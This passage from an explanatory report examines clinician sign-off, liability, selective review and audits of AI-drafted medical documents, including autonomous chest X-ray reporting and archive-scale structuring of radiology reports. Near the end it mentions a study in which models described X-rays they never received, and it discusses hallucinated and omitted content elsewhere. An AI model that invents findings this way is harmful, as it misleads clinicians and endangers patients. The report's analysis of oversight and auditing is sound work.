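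Professional bodies elsewhere take a similar position. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing boards, stated in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their use of AI and for responding to its recommendations. The Korean thoracic radiologists who agreed that X-ray drafts were suitable for health screening did so on the condition that a radiologist validates each one. These statements don't have the force of a statute, but they can influence what a court considers reasonable care.

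### Telling the patient

Texas requires disclosure when a model is used for diagnosis, and California requires it when a model's message to a patient has not been reviewed. In the EU and the UK, data protection law requires organisations to tell patients how their data is processed, but not to label each letter that a model helped to write.

An ambient scribe records the patient before there is any draft to review, so the question of consent comes up earlier. O'Kane and colleagues cite a survey in which only 59% of general practitioners routinely sought patients' consent and only 66% had read the product's terms and conditions. A doctor who hasn't read the terms may be unable to explain to the patient who keeps the recording.

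The wording of the explanation also matters. In another study in their review, 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would censor what they told the doctor, so fuller disclosure may help patients make a better-informed choice but leave some doctors with a less complete history.

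None of this replaces clinician review. A patient who knows that a model wrote the letter may read it more sceptically, but still won't know that it should have mentioned a kidney test.

### Liability for a signed error

Suppose a doctor signs a summary that wrongly says the woman with pneumonia continues ramipril. Her family doctor prescribes it, and her kidneys suffer lasting damage. In a negligence claim, she would broadly have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The fact that software wrote the summary would not be a defence by itself, because the doctor adopted the text by signing it.

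The doctor is rarely the only possible defendant. An NHS hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. A German hospital is liable under its treatment contract with the patient. In the United States, a hospital's liability depends partly on whether the doctor is an employee or an independent contractor. A hospital may also be negligent itself if it chose an unsafe tool or gave its doctors no realistic chance to check the drafts. The family doctor could share the blame if the rest of the letter should have raised doubts about the drug.

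Claims against the developer are harder to predict. A developer can argue that it sold a drafting aid and told clinicians to review the output, so the clinician's signature broke the causal link between the software and the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such claims easier to pursue by expressly treating software as a product.

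Electronic records could also change the evidence available to a court. A log might show that the doctor signed a three-page summary four seconds after opening it, or that she opened the right note and corrected two other errors. If the hospital has kept the original draft, the court can see which mistakes came from the model.

No court appears to have published a ruling on who must pay when a clinician signs a model's erroneous draft and the error injures a patient. In the nearest regulatory action, the Texas attorney general settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, over the very low error rates the company had advertised. The company denied wrongdoing. The settlement required it to be more open about accuracy, but did not decide whether any doctor had been wrong to sign a summary.

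### One unreviewed letter in four places

Suppose a hospital's software writes the discharge letter for the woman with pneumonia. The letter says that she continues ramipril and leaves out the kidney test. The software adds the ward doctor's electronic signature, files the letter in the record and sends it to the family doctor, with a copy to the patient. Nobody reads the letter before it is sent, and it doesn't mention AI.

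| Place | Signing | Reviewing | Telling the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Breach of the Medicare condition | Breach of S.B. 1188 if the use was diagnostic | Breach of S.B. 1188 if the use was diagnostic |
| California | Breach of the Medicare condition | No separate breach of AB 3030 | Breach of AB 3030 for the patient's copy |
| England | No specific law on AI drafts, but the signature is misleading | Contrary to NHS England's guidance | No duty to label the letter |
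| Germany | No specific law on AI drafts, but the signature is misleading | Probable breach of the duty to treat with professional care | No duty to label the letter |

In both American states, the hospital breaches the Medicare condition because the doctor took no action to verify the entry. In Texas, the outcome under S.B. 1188 depends on whether the letter does more than summarise. In California, a disclaimer and contact instructions on the patient's copy would have satisfied AB 3030, although the kidney test would still be missing. AB 3030 doesn't apply to the family doctor's copy.

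An English hospital would have met its contractual 24-hour deadline for sending the letter. But English care regulations require it to keep accurate and complete records, and this letter is inaccurate and incomplete. The German Civil Code requires hospitals to document essential findings and treatment and to keep doctors' letters in the patient's file. Filing a letter that contradicts the notes would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of that duty.

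Device law concerns the software, so the table leaves it out. But if the product is a medical device and its instructions require clinician review, the hospital used it outside its intended purpose by sending the letter without that review.

If the ward doctor had clicked "sign" without reading the letter, it would be just as dangerous, but the American breach would be much harder to detect because the record would contain a genuine signature with a time and date. In California, the patient's copy would still need a disclaimer because the doctor had not read the letter. In England and Germany, the doctor would personally bear more of the responsibility.

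### Does sign-off protect patients or move the blame?

Requiring sign-off gives a clinician the power to stop a report, correct the ramipril error or ask the patient about medicines that nobody wrote down. It also gives the family doctor someone to call. Unlike the software, the signer has a reason to look for mistakes, because they may lose their licence or face a claim. The improvement from editing in the Kyoto trial shows that review can be more than a formality.

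Critics can still object that a signature doesn't show that a review took place. Clinicians miss errors, especially omissions, even when they do read the draft. If a hospital shortens appointments because drafts are supposed to save time, clinicians lose the time they need for checking but remain answerable for the result. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the American health group Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay that he already spends time correcting his scribe's notes and worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect the scribe to save time. Kaiser replied that it does not require clinicians to use AI.

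The rules give the critics some support. The Medicare guidelines, S.B. 1188 and AB 3030 set no minimum review time and no limit on missed errors, so a hospital can formally comply even when its doctors sign hundreds of drafts they had no time to read. HTI-5 reduces what developers must disclose but not what clinicians must verify.

A better remedy than abolishing sign-off is to give the hospital duties that match the clinician's. Without sign-off, a patient harmed by a letter would have even more trouble finding out who should have prevented the harm. The hospital's duties could include scheduling time for review, giving reviewers access to the source, and testing how many planted errors they catch. It would then be fair to hold a doctor responsible for missing an error that colleagues usually find under the same conditions. If most colleagues also missed it, the hospital's way of working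 would be the more likely cause.

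## Which reports could safely be released with less review?

Structured copies of archived radiology reports are the best candidates for release without individual review, as long as only researchers use them and the originals stay available. A clinician still needs to read every medication list, referral letter and CT impression. Certified software can already report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but it is not a language model, and it leaves every doubtful image to a person.

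### What raises or lowers the need for review

The need for review depends first on how much harm a likely error would do, and then on whether the model has to interpret information or only copy it. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4's inaccuracies and unsupported statements were most common in the plan, while its omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and physical examination. A hospital could therefore ask reviewers to check the plan mainly for false or unsupported statements, and the history and examination mainly for omissions.

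Review is more important when the source is incomplete. It matters less if a later reader is likely to notice an error in time, but that can depend on luck. The man whose NHS record wrongly listed diabetes had a routine blood test the day after his invitation to eye screening arrived. According to rationals, the nurse there questioned the entry. The entry was labelled as written by an AI tool, but the invitation was still sent.

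The last two conditions are whether anyone can undo the consequences and whether the hospital has tested this exact model on this kind of document. Here is how the conditions apply to four documents:

| Condition | Discharge medication list | Referral letter | CT impression | Structured copy of an archived report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a likely error | High: wrong drug or dose | Varies with the urgency | High: missed or invented disease | Low, if only researchers use it |
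| Task | Mostly extraction | Summary and a judgement of urgency | Interpretation | Extraction and sorting |
| Source | Often contains outdated lists | May lack what the patient said | Findings, sometimes without the scan | The complete original report |
| Later reader who might notice | Pharmacist, family doctor or patient | Specialist, at the appointment | Clinician who also reads the findings | Researcher who opens the original |
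| Can anyone undo it? | Not once the patient has taken the drug | Not the lost time | Not after the wrong treatment | Yes, by running the software again |
| Local test before lighter review | Current drugs and doses, against a pharmacist's list | Urgency and the question asked | Serious findings, against the scan | Template and content, against the original |
| Reasonable review now | Every list | Every letter | Every impression | A random sample |

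The medication list needs review even though the task is mostly extraction, because the model may copy from an outdated list.

A specialist who receives a referral letter can catch errors by questioning the patient, but the letter also determines how soon they meet. A clinic that wanted to try lighter review could more safely start with routine requests for hearing tests than with referrals for suspected cancer. In the Kyoto trial, unedited model-drafted referral letters scored worse than the physicians' own, so the clinic would need to test even routine letters locally.

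For CT impressions, Huang and colleagues conclude that results from chest X-rays with standard wording may not carry over to complex scans. Skipping review would also save little time, because impressions are short.

### The arithmetic of selective review

In selective review, a checking model reads every draft and a clinician reads only the drafts it flags. Suppose a fraction *e* of drafts has a serious error, the checker flags a fraction *s* of those, and the clinician catches and corrects a fraction *c* of the errors in the drafts they read. The share of reports that still have a serious error is

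e(1 − s × c).

With illustrative values of *e* = 10%, *s* = 80% and *c* = 70%, this is 4.4%. The table shows this result and several variations for 1,000 drafts, 100 of which have one serious error each:

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors left | Share of reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the drafts | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| A clinician reads every draft | 70 | 30 | 3% |
| Selective review, *s* = 80% | 56 | 44 | 4.4% |
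| Selective review, *s* = 30% | 21 | 79 | 7.9% |
| *s* = 80%, and the checker's misses are all among the clinician's | 70 | 30 | 3% |
| *s* = 80% and *c* = 70%, except for 40 errors that neither can detect | 34 | 66 | 6.6% |

Selective review can save a lot of work. If the checker also flags 10% of the 900 sound drafts, the clinician reads 170 drafts instead of 1,000. However, 14 additional serious errors would go uncaught compared with full reading. The clinician could use some of the saved time to read more carefully, but would have to catch 87.5% of the flagged errors instead of 70% to make up the difference.

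If a checker flags only 30% of errors, which is a realistic figure for omissions, even a perfect clinician who reads only the flagged drafts would leave 70 of every 100 errors uncorrected. Clinicians also miss many omissions in the drafts they do read. If 10% of drafts contained an error and clinicians caught 30% of the errors they could see, 9.1% of reports would still have an error when clinicians read only flagged drafts, compared with 7% when they read every draft.

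The formula assumes that the clinician is as likely to catch a flagged error as an unflagged one, but the checker and the clinician may share blind spots. If the 20 errors the checker misses are all among the 30 that the clinician would miss anyway, the clinician still sees every error they can catch, so selective review does as well as full reading. But the 20 unflagged errors become very hard to discover. If a second clinician with the same blind spots audited the unflagged drafts, they would find nothing wrong, and the hospital might conclude that its checker had missed no errors.

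Shared blind spots matter more if the hospital estimated *s* and *c* from errors that are easier to find. Suppose it planted false statements in test drafts and measured *s* as 80% and *c* as 70%, but 40 of the 100 real errors are omissions that neither the checker nor the clinician can detect. Selective review then leaves 66 errors, 50% more than the hospital expected. Having clinicians read every draft in full would still leave 58.

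A hospital can also vary how many drafts it releases unread. Ye and colleagues describe risk–coverage curves, which show how the error rate changes as a model handles a larger share of cases and abstains on fewer uncertain ones. For clinical reports, the curve would show how many drafts could be released unread before the rate of serious errors exceeded the hospital's limit.

### Chest X-rays that software reports alone

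The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its class IIb CE mark allows it to be sold in Europe as a medical device. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that ChestLink reports only images it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The company restricts it to normal images partly because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities and partly because the software doesn't have the patient's history.

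Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. ChestLink first analyses a hospital's old X-rays to show how many it could report there. It then writes preliminary reports that staff monitor and, in the third stage, it reports alone. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups, including those of drivers and people going to work abroad.

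Researchers in Denmark tested ChestLink version 2.6 on X-rays from 1,529 patients (Diagnostic Imaging, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*). 1,100 of the X-rays were abnormal, and ChestLink recognised 99.1% of these. RSNA reports that it cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. Oxipit reports a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% in a Finnish study of primary care patients.

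Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, studied a different product, Annalise CXR Enterprise version 2.38, at five NHS hospital sites for a year. This was a silent trial, in which the software ran in the background without affecting care. The next table uses the published figures to work out how many X-rays each product called normal and how many of those were wrong:

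| Study | X-rays | Called normal by the software | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 abnormal (7.7%) |
| ChestLink, Finland | 9,579 | About 1,700 (18%) | About 10 abnormal (0.6%) |
| Annalise, England | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 with a clinically significant miss (0.25%) |

In the Danish study, ChestLink missed only 0.9% of abnormal X-rays (a sensitivity of 99.1%), but about one in 13 of its normal reports was wrong. Most of the patients had an abnormality, so a small miss rate produced many errors relative to the few X-rays that ChestLink cleared. The Finnish patients were healthier, and the software also missed a smaller share of their abnormalities. A hospital therefore needs to know the error rate among the reports it would release.

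Some of the ten Danish errors may have been harmless, and only one involved a critical finding. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the study counted even chronic changes and anatomical variants as abnormal. This broad definition may also help explain why ChestLink's sensitivity was nearly 27% higher than that of the radiologists' reports, since a radiologist may deliberately leave out an old scar.

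Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays, but most of the 63,083 would have gone to a radiologist anyway. Among the X-rays that the software called normal, the rate is five times as high, or one in 400. The researchers propose giving these X-rays lower priority, which is safer than leaving them unread.

These results apply only to the products and versions tested. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* assessed ChestEye, another Oxipit product, on X-rays from 1,470 patients. ChestEye labelled 93 of the 263 abnormal X-rays as having no findings. It assists radiologists rather than replacing them, so this result is not evidence that ChestLink is unsafe. But a hospital could badly misjudge the risk if it relied on the maker's name or on results for a related product.

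A report that correctly calls an X-ray normal can still be inadequate. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. They add that British radiation rules currently require a human to sign the report, so ChestLink could not report on its own in the UK.

Mammography may be next. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each remaining mammogram, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the software immediately.

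### Two million archived radiology reports

In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a whole archive without anyone reviewing the individual results. The archive, at the Technical University of Munich, held about 2.2 million usable reports from 2010 to 2025, mostly in free text. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, chose one or more of 150 templates for each report and sorted the content under the template's headings. If a report had no information for a heading, the model had to write "not mentioned".

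It produced structured versions of 96.5% of the reports. Checking each one for a minute would have taken about 35,000 hours, which was unrealistic, so the researchers tested samples instead.

The model picked an appropriate template for 82.3% of 914 randomly chosen reports. It did so for 87.7% of reports on one part of the body and 54.1% of reports on several. In a separate sample, five residents corrected 920 X-ray and CT reports whose templates they considered appropriate. They left 88.7% of the fields unchanged and flagged unsupported content in 11 reports (1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports). Only 143 of the 920 reports needed no change, although many of the changes were probably small.

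At those rates, the archive would contain about 20,000 X-ray and CT reports with unsupported content. This is a rough estimate, because the residents' sample overrepresented rare templates. An error in one report in a hundred may be tolerable for a researcher counting pneumonia cases over 16 years, but it would not be for a doctor treating a patient with one of those reports.

The template errors could distort research more, because they are not random. CT reports covering several body parts often come from scans done to check how far a cancer has spread. A study using the structured archive might therefore lose or misclassify cancer patients more often than other patients.

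Puttkammer and colleagues argue that omissions are easier to handle than invented content because they leave a visibly empty field. An empty field only helps if someone compares it with the original, because "Not mentioned" looks the same whether the radiologist never commented on the lungs or the model overlooked the comment. A field can also be partly complete, in which case it isn't visibly empty. Incomplete transcription was the main error in 63 of the 100 reports with the lowest similarity scores.

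They also propose using a similarity score to choose which reports a person should review, since all 11 reports with unsupported content scored in the lowest 30%. But the score compared the model's output with the version the residents had corrected, which a new report doesn't have. Deleting an invented sentence also lowers the similarity by itself. The researchers would have to show that comparing the output with the original report works as well.

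### Unreviewed drafts in clinical use

It is unclear whether any hospital deliberately sends out free-text clinical reports that a language model wrote and nobody has read. Published accounts of live use usually describe a reviewer. For example, Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* (2025) describes software that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft explanations of test results for patients and lets physicians edit each draft before sending it.

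SimonMed, a large American chain of imaging centres, says it is exploring the use of a model that processes images and text to write chest X-ray reports autonomously (SimonMed, 2026). It still calls the model investigational.

### The case for tiers and the case for reading everything

Supporters of tiered review want clinicians to spend their time on the cases that need it most. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* notes that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images, which may make them more likely to miss something. Nash and colleagues add that about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Delays can also harm patients, and requiring radiologists to read every image does not increase the number of radiologists available to do it.

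Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, wants radiologists to read only the breast screening images that software has flagged. He said his hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reports by AI alone would immediately lead to patient harm and deaths.

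Both claims go beyond the evidence on chest X-rays. The software in the NHS trial classified only a fifth of X-rays as normal, which would leave radiologists with most of their work. It also missed something clinically significant in one of every 400 of those. Hospitals would have to weigh that risk against the misses and delays that already occur.

In a 2025 debate, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI could interpret chest X-rays alone because doctors no longer use them for diagnosis. Warren Gefter, also of Penn, replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough for total autonomy. In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. Jha's premise seems too broad, since an X-ray can still reveal a collapsed lung that needs urgent treatment. But Gefter's objection to total autonomy does not rule out autonomy for a narrow group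 of clearly normal images.

Hong, the Stanford radiologist who compared four generative models, sets stricter conditions for autonomy, requiring zero hallucinations, consistent findings and a clear legal framework. Hospitals don't hold radiologists to a standard of zero hallucinations, and radiologists' own reports contained occasional hallucinations in the Seoul comparison. A more practical requirement would be that unread reports cause no more harm than those clinicians write under normal working conditions.

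Tiered review could also make the remaining work harder. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only difficult cases may tire sooner and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees need normal images to learn from. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist. Doctors who review only flagged discharge summaries could have the same problems, because they would rarely see a good one.

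Patients may object as well. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Nash and colleagues recommend labelling autonomous reports and letting patients opt out. They also want clinicians to be able to request a radiologist's reading, which would help when a normal report doesn't fit the patient's symptoms.

### Audits, stopping rules and re-testing

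When nobody reads the reports before release, a hospital loses its usual way of noticing mistakes. Nash and colleagues consider incident reports insufficient because staff rarely report problems with devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal.

The audit sample has to be random and include unflagged reports. If auditors look only at complaints or flagged drafts, they learn little about the errors that went unnoticed. They also need the source material and enough time to read it.

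Small audits are likely to miss rare errors. At the NHS trial's rate of one serious miss in 400, a sample of 100 has only a 22% chance of containing at least one. If auditors find no errors in 300 reports, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.25% would take about 1,200 reports without an error.

A stopping rule sets in advance which result will end unreviewed release. Suppose a hospital accepts serious errors in 1% of its structured reports, audits 100 reports a month and returns to full review if four or more contain serious errors. If the true rate stays at 1%, the rule will stop the system by mistake in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, there is a 74% chance that the rule will stop the system in the first month and a 93% chance that it will do so within two. For discharge letters, a single death or serious injury might be a better trigger than a monthly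 count.

Vara's software includes such a rule. It tracks cancer detection, recalls of patients for further tests, and equipment changes at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these measures move outside set limits. A similar system for discharge summaries could track their length, how many lack a follow-up plan, and how often family doctors phone with questions. These signals are quick to collect but can't replace an audit, because a summary of normal length with a follow-up plan can still leave out the kidney test.

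Performance can drift without any change to the software, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. An update can change it suddenly. When SimonMed trained its model further on more than 150,000 of its own examinations, the model's sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, while overall specificity fell modestly. The new version might be better for most patients, but it would make different mistakes, so an audit of the old version would no longer apply.

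After an update to the model, its instructions or the data it receives, a hospital should run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases and compare the serious errors. It should also include recent cases, in case the developers have tuned the new version to the past ones. The hospital should retest the checking model too, because it may have learned to recognise errors that the new version no longer makes.

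The test set should also include cases with missing inputs. Futurism describes a Stanford study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which models gave detailed descriptions of X-rays they had never received. A safe system should stop and report the missing image. If the new version passes, the hospital can return to Oxipit's second stage and have clinicians review every draft for a while before it releases any reports unread.
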